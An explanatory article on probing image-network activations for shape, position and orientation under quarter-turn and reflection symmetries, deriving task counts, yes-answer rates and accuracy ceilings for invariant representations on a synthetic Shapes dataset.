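# Probing neural networks for shape, position and orientation when images can be rotated

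## Background: probes, activations and the symmetries of an image

A neural network for images computes its output in a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The numbers that one layer computes for one image are the layer's activations for that image. They form a vector, a list of fixed length that corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The way a layer's activations encode its inputs is the layer's representation of them. A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to these vectors to find out whether a simple classifier can detect some property of the image from them, such as the presence of a triangle.

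Activation vectors can be much shorter than the images. In *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) trained small networks to compress and then rebuild synthetic images of 64 by 64 pixels, with one shape in each quarter. Each image enters the network as 4,096 numbers, and the middle layer has 256 activations. Nobody can tell by looking at those 256 numbers whether the top-left shape is a rectangle or which way it points, but a probe can test whether the activations contain this information.

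### Training a probe

The researcher starts with a trained network and freezes its weights. They run a set of images through it, store the activations of one layer, and pair each stored vector with a yes-or-no label, such as whether the image contains a triangle. They then fit a classifier that predicts the label from the vector. They score it on images that were not used for fitting, because a classifier with 256 inputs can match a small set of labels by luck. Storing the activations also saves time. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) could process about 100 training images a second when they ran them through one large image network, and about 6,000 a second when they read saved activations from disk.

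The usual choice for a yes/no property is the logistic probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squashes the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here h is the activation vector, and the weights w and the constant b are fitted. Alain and Bengio used the version for any number of classes, softmax(Wh + b), which exponentiates each class's score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. With two classes, this reduces to σ of the difference between the two scores, which is the formula above.

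In a layer with only two activations, a half-trained probe might have w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. An image with activations (1.5, 0.5) gets the score 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, so p = 0.88, and the probe is fairly confident that the shape is present. An image with activations (0.2, 1.1) gets 0.4 − 1.1 − 0.5 = −1.2, so p = 0.23, and the probe predicts that the shape is absent. Suppose the second image does contain the shape. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the right answer. One step of gradient descent on this image adds a multiple of (1 − p)h to w and the same multiple of (1 − p) to b. If the multiple is 1, the weights become (2.15, −0.15) and the constant becomes 0.27. The second image now gets p = 0.63, and the first rises to 0.97. An image without the shape has the opposite effect, adding a multiple of −ph to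 w and of −p to b, and training continues until the changes from the two kinds of image balance.

Because the score is a weighted sum, the boundary between yes and no is flat. It is a straight line for two activations and a flat 255-dimensional surface for 256. A linear probe can therefore classify every image correctly only if the property is linearly separable, meaning that one such boundary puts all the yes images on one side and all the no images on the other. Fitting the probe is also a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio point out, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Poor accuracy therefore almost always comes from the activations or the data, not from an unlucky training run.

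Probing is ordinary classification with a different aim. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) contrasts conventional classifiers, which are built to perform well in the real world, with probes, which measure how easily a property can be decoded from the activations. This is a reason to keep probes small, because a large probe might learn to compute the property itself, and its score would then reflect the probe more than the network.

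### A short history of probing

The earliest probing work was on language. In the survey *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the method to two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and the other by Gupta and colleagues. Both groups trained classifiers on word embeddings (vectors that represent words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. A year later, Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for image networks. They called their linear classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers, which can take readings at many points in a system without disturbing it.

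Their best-known result is for ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Probes for those classes had an error of 99% on the pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, and the error fell at almost every step between. Part of this fall may be due to the length of the probes' inputs. To keep the probes manageable, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel (one of the stacked maps that make up a layer) over the height and width of the image, so probes on later layers, which have more channels, had many more numbers to work with. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across the six blocks with 1,024 channels, so input length doesn't explain the whole trend. This averaging is a problem for anyone who wants to probe for position, because it discards most of the information about where things are.

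A linear probe can do better on a later layer even though each layer can only preserve or lose the information about the image that it receives from the layer before. Alain and Bengio explain this by comparing a picture of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains at least as much information, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only from the picture. Similarly, a linear probe measures how well a linear classifier can use the information in a layer. Alain and Bengio also found that layers can make information easier to use without any training. In a small network for handwritten digits, the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers while the weights were still random. A good probe score therefore doesn't prove that a network learned the property.

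Probing was already a standard tool for language networks when Belinkov's survey appeared, and the survey mostly lists what can go wrong with it. A probing score depends on the network, its training data, the probe and the images or sentences in the probing set, so a score like 87.8 means little without something to compare it to. A probe may also find a property that the network doesn't use to produce its output. Finally, researchers have to choose the property in advance, so a probe for triangles won't reveal whether the network encodes circles.

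According to *LPASS* (2025), researchers typically place a linear probe after each layer of a large language model, and they have used such probes to study hallucinations and how models encode computer code. *Probing Network Decisions* (2025) trained a compact probe on a classifier's hidden activations to predict whether the classifier would get an input right. The classifier tended to put more of its probability on one class for inputs where the probe predicted a correct answer, which fits the paper's hypothesis that the probe was detecting the classifier's uncertainty.

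### Quarter turns and reflections

Rotating an image changes the position and orientation of the shapes in it. Tracking these changes takes a little group theory.

A square image still fits its frame after a rotation of 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. If r is a quarter turn anticlockwise and e is the identity, which leaves the image unchanged, these four rotations are e, r, r² and r³. Applying any two in succession gives one of the four, and each has one that undoes it (r³ undoes r). A set of transformations that has these two properties and contains the identity is called a group, and this one is named C4. *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks* (2025) defines C4 as addition on the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 modulo 4, where adding 1 corresponds to turning the image by 90°.

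D4 has eight members, the four rotations and four reflections (left to right, top to bottom, and across each diagonal). Some texts call the same group D8. Unlike in C4, the order of operations matters in D4. With the origin at the centre of the image, r sends the point (x, y) to (−y, x), and the left-right reflection m sends it to (−x, y). Applying r and then m sends (x, y) to (y, x), which is a reflection across the diagonal that rises to the right. Applying m and then r sends it to (−y, −x), which is a reflection across the other diagonal.

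So far these are transformations of a square. A group action carries them over to other things: it matches every transformation with a change to every item in some set, so that doing h and then g has the same effect as the single transformation gh. For images the rule is

$$(gx)(u) = x(g^{-1}u)$$

As Cohen and Welling (2016) explain in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, the new value at pixel u is the old value at the pixel that g moves to u. For example, if a four-pixel image has a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, a quarter turn anticlockwise puts b and d in the top row and a and c in the bottom row. The four quarters of a larger image change places in the same way, and the contents of each quarter also turn.

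The orbit of an item is the set of items the group can turn it into, and its stabiliser is the set of transformations that leave it unchanged. *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* (2026) describes how C4 sorts the pixels of a grid with an even number of pixels per side into orbits of four. A 64 by 64 image therefore has 1,024 pixel orbits. The orbits of whole images can differ in size. The table gives the sizes of the orbit and stabiliser for a few simple figures, each drawn at the centre of an empty image.

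| Figure | Orbit, C4 | Stabiliser, C4 | Orbit, D4 | Stabiliser, D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter F | 4 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Letter C | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Letter S | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Horizontal bar | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Disc | 1 | 4 | 1 | 8 |

In every row, the size of the orbit times the size of the stabiliser equals the size of the group, four or eight, and this holds for any finite group. If g and h turn a picture into the same result, then applying g and then undoing h returns the picture to where it started, so that combination belongs to the stabiliser. The group therefore splits into sets, one for each member of the orbit, and each set is as large as the stabiliser. This rule makes orientations easy to count. Of the eight shapes that Erdogan and Lucic drew, the rectangle and the diagonal line look the same after a half turn, so they have two orientations under C4, while the other six shapes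 have four.

### Invariant and equivariant activations

Let f be anything that one computes from an image x, whether a single number or a whole layer of activations. It is invariant if transforming the image makes no difference to it:

$$f(gx) = f(x)$$

It is equivariant if transforming the image changes it in a fixed, predictable way:

$$f(gx) = \rho(g)\,f(x)$$

The action matrix ρ(g) depends on the transformation and not on the image.

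The total brightness of a picture is invariant under quarter turns, since a turn moves the pixels around and leaves their sum alone. Now compute the brightness of each quarter separately and list the values clockwise from the top left, say (9, 1, 4, 2). After a quarter turn anticlockwise the list reads (1, 4, 2, 9). Every picture's list moves up one place like this, with the first entry going to the end, so the list is equivariant, with

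$$\rho(r) = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&1\\ 1&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Applying this matrix four times restores the original list, just as four quarter turns restore the picture. The brightness of the top-left quarter alone is neither invariant nor equivariant, because it changes from 9 to 1 and the 1 could not have been predicted from the 9. So the vector as a whole can change predictably even when no single activation does.

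Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which every action matrix is the identity. It loses information, so a total of 16 does not show which quarter was the bright one. More generally, Cohen and Welling point out that invariant features cannot show whether the parts of an image are in the right spatial arrangement. The choice between the two depends on the task. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) describes a network for microscope images whose last layer pools over the four orientations to give either an invariant output for classifying an image or an output that turns with the image for marking regions in it. *Equivariant neural networks and equivarification* (2019) describes a network that gives both kinds of output at once, by reporting the number in a picture and its angle of rotation. A quarter turn of the picture leaves the number unchanged and adds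 90° to the angle.

Unlike those networks, ordinary ones do not have the symmetry built in. Cohen and Welling show that a standard convolutional layer, which slides the same small filters across the whole image, is equivariant to shifts but generally not to rotations, unless it has learned rotated copies of its filters. Finding out whether an action matrix exists for a given trained network's activations requires measurement.

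### Three properties and one rotation

If a picture has an upright letter L in its top-left quarter, rotating the picture a quarter turn anticlockwise moves the L to the bottom left and lays it on its side. The rotation changes the letter's position and orientation but not its shape. Rotating a whole image never moves a shape to another quarter without also turning it.

A network might encode shape, position and orientation separately, jointly or not at all. If it learned only to name shapes, it could discard position and orientation without harming its output. A network that has to rebuild the picture must keep them, but it could still store them in a form that a simple probe fails to read. The difference between separate and joint encoding shows up when the picture contains more than one shape. Suppose some activations register that there is an L and a T, and others register that the top-left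 and bottom-right quarters are occupied. If the two letters swap places, none of those activations change. A probe could read from them that there is an L and that the top-left quarter is occupied, but it could only guess whether the L is there. To tell, it would need activations that encode shape and position jointly. This is why Erdogan and Lucic wrote tasks for each shape on its own, with a position, with an orientation, and with both.

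## Building yes/no tasks from shape, position and orientation

Erdogan and Lucic's Shapes dataset consists of synthetic images. Each image has four quarters of 32 by 32 pixels, and each quarter contains a shape picked at random from a fixed set of eight, which includes a horizontal rectangle, a diagonal line and a C. Because there are so few shapes and positions, anyone can work out an image's label for every task from a one-line description of the image, as well as how often the answer to each task will be yes.

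### Four families of task

The tasks fall into four families, named after the properties they involve. Here s is one of the eight shapes, p is one of the four quarters and o is an orientation.

- S(s): is shape s anywhere in the image?
- SP(s, p): is shape s in quarter p, whichever way it points?
- SO(s, o): is shape s in orientation o, in any quarter?
- SPO(s, p, o): is shape s in quarter p and in orientation o?

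An example image has a C opening to the right in each left-hand quarter, a horizontal rectangle at the top right and a diagonal line at the bottom right. The answer is yes for 14 tasks and no for the rest.

| Family | Tasks with the answer yes | Yes | Tasks in family |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | C; rectangle; diagonal | 3 | 8 |
| SP | C top left; C bottom left; rectangle top right; diagonal bottom right | 4 | 32 |
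| SO | C opening right; rectangle horizontal; diagonal as drawn | 3 | 28 |
| SPO | C top left, opening right; C bottom left, opening right; rectangle top right, horizontal; diagonal bottom right, as drawn | 4 | 112 |

The second C adds nothing to the S and SO rows, because those tasks ignore position, but it adds a yes to each of the other two rows.

The task counts in the last column follow from the numbers of shapes, positions and orientations. The eight shapes give eight S tasks, and each shape can be in any of four quarters, which gives 32 SP tasks. Two of the shapes have two orientations and six have four, so there are 2 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 28 SO tasks, one for each pair of shape and orientation. Each pair can occur in any of the four quarters, which gives 112 SPO tasks and a total of 180 tasks. Erdogan and Lucic give the calculation for the SP tasks as "8 shapes × 4 orientations", where they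 must mean four positions. The slip doesn't change the count here, but for a three-by-three grid the formula as written would give 32 tasks instead of 72.

The SPO answers for an image determine the rest of the 180 answers. For example, SP(C, top left) is yes exactly when one of the four SPO tasks for a C at the top left is yes. But the SP and SO answers don't always determine the SPO answers. Suppose the C at the bottom left opened upwards instead. The image would then contain a C at the top left and a C that opens upwards, but the C at the top left would not open upwards. A probe that combined the SP and SO answers would wrongly answer yes to the SPO task for an upward-opening C at the top left. Images like this one make the SPO tasks a test of whether the activations encode position and orientation jointly.

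### Counting a shape's orientations

A shape's number of orientations is the size of its orbit, which is the size of the group divided by the size of the stabiliser. Under C4 it can therefore be one, two or four. A shape with one orientation, such as a disc or a plus sign, would have a single SO task identical to its S task, but none of the eight shapes has only one orientation.

Each orientation label stands for a set of turns that give the same picture. For the rectangle, one label covers turns of 0° and 180° and the other covers 90° and 270°. If every shape had four labels, one per turn, identical pictures of a horizontal rectangle would carry different labels. If the two turns were equally common, the correct answer to "is the rectangle turned by 0°?" would be yes for half of these pictures and no for the other half. No classifier could do better than chance on them, and the low score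 would look like a shortcoming of the network.

Under D4, a shape with no mirror line, such as the letter F, gains four rotated copies of its mirror image, while the orientation counts for the rectangle, the diagonal line and the C stay the same. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, the retitled and extended version of Erdogan and Lucic's paper, uses the same 180 tasks for both groups and defines only two or four orientations per shape. It says that only the rectangle and the C are invariant under flips, which must mean top-to-bottom flips, since a reflection across a diagonal of the image can also leave the diagonal line unchanged. If the other five shapes all lack a mirror line, a complete set of labels for D4 would have 2 + 2 + 4 + 5 × 8 = 48 pairs of shape and orientation, and the number of tasks would rise from 180 to 280.

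With only four labels, the researcher has to decide how to label a backward F. One option is to answer no to all four SO tasks for F, which makes yes answers rarer. Another is to ignore the flip and label the F by its number of anticlockwise quarter turns, but this only works if the researcher also fixes the order of the flip and the turns. Turning an F a quarter anticlockwise and then flipping it left to right gives the same picture as flipping it first and then turning it a quarter clockwise. The first counts as one anticlockwise quarter turn and the second as three, so two programs that generate the same images could label them differently.

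### How pose estimation handles the same problem

Pose estimation researchers train networks to find an object's position and orientation, for example so that a robot can grasp it. They have tried several ways to label symmetric objects. *Towards Symmetry-sensitive Pose Estimation* (Kriegler, Beleznai and Gelautz, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a rectangle turned by 5° and by 185°. The two pictures are identical, so no function from pictures to angles can give the correct angle for both.

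Scarvelis, Benhaim and Zhang (2025), in *Symmetry-Robust 3D Orientation Estimation*, showed that if a network is trained on such labels to minimise the squared error, its best answer is an average over all the orientations in which the object looks the same. In their example, a bench looks the same after a half turn. The two correct answers point in opposite directions and cancel, so every rotation about the vertical axis is an equally good solution to the training problem. This corresponds to the coin toss for the rectangle with four labels.

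The simplest fix is to restrict the range of angles, for instance by recording the rectangle's angle only between 0° and 180°. Every picture then has one label, but Kriegler and colleagues point out that the labels jump at the edge of the range. Rectangles at 175° and 5° look nearly the same, since they are only 10° apart, yet their labels differ by 170°. Other researchers keep the labels unchanged and count any of the equivalent answers as fully correct. Kriegler and colleagues are wary of this scoring because it leaves less reason to deal with the ambiguity. A third group of methods predicts the whole set of valid poses.

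Richter-Klug and Frese (2020), in *Handling Object Symmetries in CNN-based Pose Estimation*, compared some of these options on a toy problem. A camera looks at the edge of a disc whose pattern repeats every 60°, and a network has to estimate how far the disc has turned. They trained each version 11 times and reported the network with the median loss. When angles were restricted to a 60° range, the network's output had to jump at the edge of the range, and its errors there were large. Accepting any equivalent angle during training gave nearly four times as much error. Early in training, different pictures pulled the network towards different equivalent answers, and it then got stuck between them. They proposed multiplying the angle by six and training the network to predict the direction of the result. A turn of 60° then becomes a full circle, so equivalent poses get the same label and the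 label has no jumps. The error was about a fifth of that for the restricted range.

The multiplication trick also gives the right labels for the Shapes dataset. Doubling the rectangle's turns of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° gives 0°, 180°, 0° and 180°, which are the two labels from the orbit count. With only four turns, no pictures fall just on either side of a boundary, so jumps in the label do no harm and one label per distinguishable picture is enough. Scarvelis and colleagues reached a similar arrangement in three dimensions. Their first network finds the orientation up to the 24 rotations that map a cube onto itself, and a second network picks one of the 24. Even then, the pipeline recovers the orientation only up to the object's own symmetries, which is enough to put the object upright and facing forwards.

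Research on pose estimation also shows that whether two orientations can be told apart depends on an object's surface appearance as well as its shape. Kriegler and colleagues counted the objects with symmetric geometry in 17 datasets. All 28 objects in the HOPE dataset had symmetric geometry, but their surface patterns broke the symmetry in every case. In T-LESS, a set of 30 industrial parts without texture, 27 were symmetric whether or not surface patterns were considered. A shaded or textured rectangle can therefore need four labels where a plain one needs two.

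### How often the answer is yes

Erdogan and Lucic report that the answer is no for about 58% of images in the S tasks, 87 to 89% in the SP and SO tasks, and 97% in the SPO tasks.

Assume that each quarter gets one of the eight shapes with equal probability, regardless of what is in the others. A given shape is missing from one quarter with probability 7/8 and from all four with probability (7/8)⁴, so

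$$P(\text{S is yes}) = 1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^4 = 0.414$$

The answer is no for the other 58.6%, which matches the stated figure. The same shape must be able to occur twice in an image, because if every image contained four different shapes, each shape would appear in half of the images.

For SP tasks, the share of yes answers is 1/8, or 12.5%. For SPO tasks, it is 1/8 × 1/4, or 3.1%, when the shape has four orientations, and 6.3% when it has two. Every image has exactly four yes answers across the 112 SPO tasks, one per quarter, so the average share is 4/112, or 3.6%. A classifier that always answered no would be right 96.4% of the time, which is why Erdogan and Lucic report F1 scores instead of accuracy.

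The share of yes answers is harder to work out for the SO tasks because it depends on how the shapes are rotated. If each shape is rotated independently at random, each quarter of the image has a 1/32 chance of containing a given four-orientation shape in a given orientation, so the share of yes answers is 1 − (31/32)⁴, or 11.9%. For a two-orientation shape, it is 1 − (15/16)⁴, or 22.8%. If all four shapes instead start in their standard orientation and rotate together with the whole image, the answer is yes when the shape is present (probability 41.4%) and the image has the right rotation (probability 1/4 for a four-orientation shape and 1/2 for a two-orientation shape). The shares are then 10.3% and 20.7%.

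| Tasks | Number of tasks | Yes, if each shape turns separately | Yes, if the whole image turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 8 | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| SP | 32 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| SO, four orientations | 24 | 11.9% | 10.3% |
| SO, two orientations | 4 | 22.8% | 20.7% |
| SPO, four orientations | 96 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| SPO, two orientations | 16 | 6.3% | 6.3% |

Averaged over the 28 SO tasks, the share of "no" answers is 86.5% if the shapes turn separately and 88.2% if the whole image turns. Only the second is within the stated range of 87 to 89%, but this is weak evidence that the whole image turns. If the range refers only to tasks with four-orientation shapes, the shares are 88.1% and 89.7%, and separate turning fits better. The stated figures are also imprecise, with 58.6% given as "about 58%" and 96.4% as 97%.

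Erdogan and Lucic don't state outright whether the shapes turn together or separately, but the text of their paper reads much more naturally if the whole image turns. They describe drawing a random shape for each quarter and never mention drawing an orientation for it. They trained their networks on images with random 90° rotations applied, and they present sample images as being "in the canonical orientation", which an image as a whole can only have if its shapes turn together.

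### Why it matters how the shapes turn

If the whole image turns, all four shapes turn by the same amount, so a probe can use any of them to tell how far. Suppose there is a C at the top left, and the task is SO for another four-orientation shape in its standard orientation. With whole-image turning, if the C is in its standard orientation, the answer is yes whenever the other shape is in one of the remaining three quarters, which has probability 1 − (7/8)³, or 33%. If the C has turned, the answer is certainly no. With separate turning, the probability of yes is 9% in both cases, because the C carries no information about its neighbours. A rectangle is less informative than a C because it looks the same after a half turn.

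A high score on an SO task can have two explanations. The activations may encode which way each shape points, or they may encode which shapes are present and, separately, which way up the picture is, without linking an orientation to a particular shape. When the whole image is turned, the second encoding is enough to answer every SO task correctly, because SO(s, o) is yes exactly when s is present and the picture is turned to o.

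The SPO tasks also become somewhat less useful when the shapes turn together, because the image with one C opening to the right and another opening upwards can't occur. If there is a C at the top left and a C somewhere that opens upwards, the one at the top left must open upwards. The SPO answer is therefore yes exactly when the SP and SO answers are both yes, so the 112 SPO tasks test nothing that the other tasks don't already test. This equivalence doesn't hold when the shapes turn separately. For a four-orientation shape, the SP and SO answers are both yes in 4.0% of images, and in about a fifth of those the SPO answer is no.

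Separate turning and whole-image turning also differ in how many images they can produce. With separate turning, each quarter can hold any of 28 pairs of shape and orientation, so there are 28⁴ = 614,656 possible images. With whole-image turning, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 arrangements and four turns, which makes 16,384 combinations. A few of these give the same image, because a half turn can change a picture made only of rectangles and diagonal lines into another standard arrangement. That leaves 16,352 distinct images, which is under 3% of the full set. Drawing more samples with whole-image turning would not produce any of the other 97%.

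Erdogan and Lucic had to turn the whole image because they wanted to study what happens to a network's activations when its input rotates. The problem limits only what the SO and SPO scores can show about individual shapes. It doesn't affect the SP tasks, where the shape in one quarter is independent of the shapes in the others under both schemes.

### Making tasks for another dataset

Anyone building similar tasks first has to decide when two figures are different shapes and when they are the same shape rotated. The 4Shapes images in *Rotating Features for Object Discovery* (Löwe, Lippe and colleagues, 2023) contain a square, a circle, a triangle pointing up and a triangle pointing down. The two triangles are separate shapes in 4Shapes, but in Erdogan and Lucic's scheme they would be one shape in two orientations. Either choice can work, but under C4 no shape on the list should be a rotated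 copy of another. If a list of letters included both a lowercase u and an n, which in many fonts is an upside-down u, some pictures would have two correct descriptions. 4Shapes also couldn't support S tasks, because every image contains all four shapes and the answer would always be yes.

Orientation labels are best computed from the pixels. A short program can apply every transformation in the group to each shape, compare the results and give each distinct picture its own label. This finds symmetries that a person would miss and rules out some that a person would wrongly assume. For example, a horizontal bar five pixels thick can't be exactly centred in a quarter 32 pixels high. It might cover rows 14 to 18, and then rows 15 to 19 after a half turn. The bar looks symmetric, but a network could tell the two pictures apart by the one-row shift, and the program would find four orientations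 where the researcher expected two. Making the bar four or six pixels thick and centring it solves the problem.

The next step is to sample a shape separately for each quarter, and then an orientation from that shape's labels. Whole-image rotations can still be studied this way. If every orientation of a shape is equally likely, rotating an image gives another image that was just as likely to be sampled, so the dataset as a whole is still symmetric under rotation.

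No sampling method gives the tasks within every family equal shares of yes answers. Drawing the shape first and then its orientation gives all eight S tasks the same share, but an SPO task for a rectangle has twice as many yes answers as one for a C. If all 28 pairs of shape and orientation are equally likely, every SPO task has 3.6% yes answers, but the S tasks have 25.7% for shapes with two orientations and 46.0% for the rest. With either method, tasks with few yes answers need a large dataset. Among 10,000 images drawn shape first, an SPO task for a shape with four orientations has only about 310 yes answers.

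Finally, the rotation itself can leave marks on the image. A quarter turn of a square image leaves none, because it only moves pixel values to new places. For a 30° turn, the program has to compute new values between the old pixels, which softens the edges, and the corners of the frame end up empty. A probe could then detect the turn from the blur or the corners without any information about the shapes. For synthetic images, drawing each shape directly at its final angle on a plain background avoids this problem. For photographs, one can turn every image by a random angle first and then on to its final angle, so that all of them are blurred twice, and keep only a disc in the middle. An object that stays fixed while the rest of the image turns can also cover a shape at some angles, so that the shape is labeled as present even though it is hidden.

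A quick check can catch most of these leaks before any network is involved. For an SPO task about the top-left quarter, the researcher blanks out that quarter in every image and fits a classifier to the remaining pixels. If the shapes were drawn and turned separately, the classifier should do no better on new images than guessing from the frequency of yes answers alone. If the whole image turns, it will do better, because the other three quarters show which way the missing shape must point.

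## How rotating the image changes a task

A yes/no task is a function t that assigns 1 (yes) or 0 (no) to every image, so the group can act on tasks as well as on images. The rule has the same form as the one for pixels:

$$(gt)(x) = t(g^{-1}x)$$

The answer to the rotated task gt for an image x is the answer to the original task t after undoing the rotation g on x. Suppose t is SP(C, top left) and g is a quarter turn anticlockwise. Undoing g moves the contents of the bottom-left quarter to the top left, so the answer to gt is yes exactly when x has a C at the bottom left. The rotated task is therefore SP(C, bottom left). If we applied g to x instead of its inverse, the rotated task would be SP(C, top right), and tasks would rotate in the opposite direction from images.

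The same argument works for all four families:

$$g\,\mathrm{S}(s) = \mathrm{S}(s) \qquad g\,\mathrm{SP}(s,p) = \mathrm{SP}(s,gp)$$

$$g\,\mathrm{SO}(s,o) = \mathrm{SO}(s,go) \qquad g\,\mathrm{SPO}(s,p,o) = \mathrm{SPO}(s,gp,go)$$

In the SPO rule, g acts on position and orientation together. *Universal Collection of Euclidean Invariants between Pairs of Position-Orientations* (2025) has a three-dimensional counterpart of this rule, in which a rotation Q sends a point x with direction n to the point Qx with direction Qn.

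### Fifty-two distinct questions

As Erdogan and Lucic note, only the S tasks are invariant to rotation. Still, a half turn leaves the four SO tasks for the rectangle and the diagonal line unchanged, because a horizontal rectangle, for example, is still horizontal afterwards. But it changes the SPO tasks for these shapes, since it moves the shape to the opposite quarter of the image.

The orbit sizes follow from the stabilisers, as they did for the shapes.

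| Family | Tasks | Rotations that leave a task unchanged | Orbit size | Orbits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 8 | all four | 1 | 8 |
| SP | 32 | 0° | 4 | 8 |
| SO, four orientations | 24 | 0° | 4 | 6 |
| SO, two orientations | 4 | 0° and 180° | 2 | 2 |
| SPO | 112 | 0° | 4 | 28 |
| Total | 180 | | | 52 |

We can check the number of orbits with Burnside's lemma, a standard result about group actions. By this lemma, the number of orbits equals the average number of tasks that a rotation leaves unchanged. The identity leaves all 180 tasks unchanged, each of the two quarter turns leaves the 8 S tasks unchanged, and the half turn leaves 12 tasks unchanged. The average is (180 + 8 + 12 + 8)/4 = 52.

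Tasks in one orbit are the same question about a picture held at different angles. If the dataset contains every rotation equally often, they also have the same share of yes answers. Averaging scores over all tasks therefore counts the same question once for each task in its orbit. The S tasks have a weight of 8/180 (4%) in an average over tasks, but 8/52 (15%) in an average over orbits. Reporting each family separately avoids having to choose between the two averages.

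### Invariant questions about place and direction

An invariant task can depend on more than which shapes are present. Joining the tasks in any orbit with "or" makes an invariant task, since a rotation only changes the order of the parts. Joining the four tasks SP(C, top left), SP(C, top right) and so on gives S(C) again, as does joining the SO tasks for the C, but joining the tasks within each of the 28 SPO orbits gives new invariant tasks.

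The diagonal line is the simplest case. One of its two SPO orbits contains the four tasks in which the line points at the centre of the image. The line falls to the right in the top left and bottom right quarters, and rises to the right in the other two. Joining these tasks with "or" asks whether a diagonal line points at the image centre, and rotating the image doesn't change the answer. The combined task depends on both position and orientation, but only relative to the image itself.

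The positions and orientations of a C form four orbits under quarter turns. In one orbit, the C faces the next quarter of the image clockwise. For example, a C at the top left that opens to the right faces the top-right quarter. After a quarter turn anticlockwise, it is at the bottom left and opens upwards, towards the top-left quarter. In another orbit, the C faces the next quarter anticlockwise, and in the other two it faces an outer edge. The C opens inwards in the first two orbits, so a task about whether it opens inwards has to join them. Under D4, which also includes reflections, these two orbits merge, because a reflection across the falling diagonal keeps a C at the top left but turns its opening from right to down.

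Invariant tasks can also involve more than one shape. One example is deciding whether there are two rectangles in opposite corners. The answer is yes if rectangles are at the top left and bottom right, or at the top right and bottom left, and a quarter turn swaps these two conditions. If each corner gets one of the eight shapes at random, the answer is yes for 1 − (63/64)² = 3.1% of images. The S answers don't determine this, because they are the same when the two rectangles are side by side.

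Whether such questions can be answered from a representation depends on what it is invariant to. *On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal* (2026) illustrates this with the same facial features in several arrangements, only some of which form a face. A network that is invariant to the pose of each part separately can fail to distinguish these arrangements. In the Shapes dataset, a representation invariant only to rotations of the whole image could still encode which way a C faces relative to its neighbours, but one invariant to a separate rotation of each quarter's contents could not.

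### Two images from one orbit

Suppose the activations f(x) are perfectly invariant, and let q be any probe on them. For every image x and rotation g,

$$q(f(gx)) = q(f(x))$$

because f(gx) and f(x) are the same vector. The probe therefore gives the same answer for every image in an orbit. If the correct answers for x and gx differ, it gets at least one of them wrong. The proof uses nothing about q except that it is a function of the activations, so a larger probe or more training data wouldn't help.

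*A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (2022) states that a network is invariant exactly when its output is a function of the input's orbit. An invariant representation may contain much less information than the orbit; for example, a layer that outputs zero for every image is invariant. By contrast, what statisticians call a maximal invariant takes a different value on each orbit, as *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (2019) explains. The 16,352 images that are possible when the whole picture turns form 4,090 orbits, so an invariant representation can take at most 4,090 different values on them.

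This leads to a general ceiling on accuracy. The best a probe can do is to give each orbit the answer that is correct for most of its images. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, proved that the accuracy of an invariant classifier is at most the average of these majority shares:

$$\text{accuracy} \le \sum_m c_m\, m$$

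Here c_m is the fraction of images in orbits where the most common label has share m. A test of the bound used pairs of images of three coloured ducks. The ducks in the second image were rotated by one of eight angles, spaced 45° apart, and the network had to name the angle. This task is invariant because rotating both images together doesn't change the angle between them.

In one version, the correct angle switched sign whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one in the first image. Left and right change when the scene turns, so the correct answer was no longer invariant to rotation. For angles of 0° and 180°, the sign makes no difference, and the majority share is 1. For the other six angles, half of each orbit has the opposite label, and the majority share is 1/2. The accuracy ceiling for the network with built-in symmetry is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. That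 network's measured accuracy matched the ceiling, and an ordinary convolutional network did better.

In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended the bound to datasets where some rotations are more common than others by weighting each image by its probability. They also trained a D4-invariant network on printed digits. A half turn makes a 6 look like a 9, so the bound limits average accuracy on those two digits to 50%. The network got 63% of sixes and 76% of nines right, while an ordinary network got 95% and 96%. The invariant network probably beat the bound because an upside-down 9 isn't quite a 6 in some fonts, so the two digits weren't always in the same orbit. It scored above 93% on each of the other eight digits, so nearly all the loss of accuracy was on the two digits whose labels a half turn changes.

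### Ceilings for the Shapes tasks

The figures in this part are calculations for the Shapes dataset, not measured scores. They assume that each quarter of the image independently gets one of the eight shapes, that all four rotations are equally likely, and that the representation is a maximal invariant, which is the best case.

Suppose an image contains k copies of shape s. Across the image's four rotations, each copy is in quarter p exactly once, so the answer to SP(s, p) is yes for k of the four. The activations don't show which rotation was used, so the chance of yes is k/4.

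| Copies of the shape | Share of images | Chance of yes | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 33.5% | 1/4 | 75% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 1/2 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3/4 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 1 | 100% |

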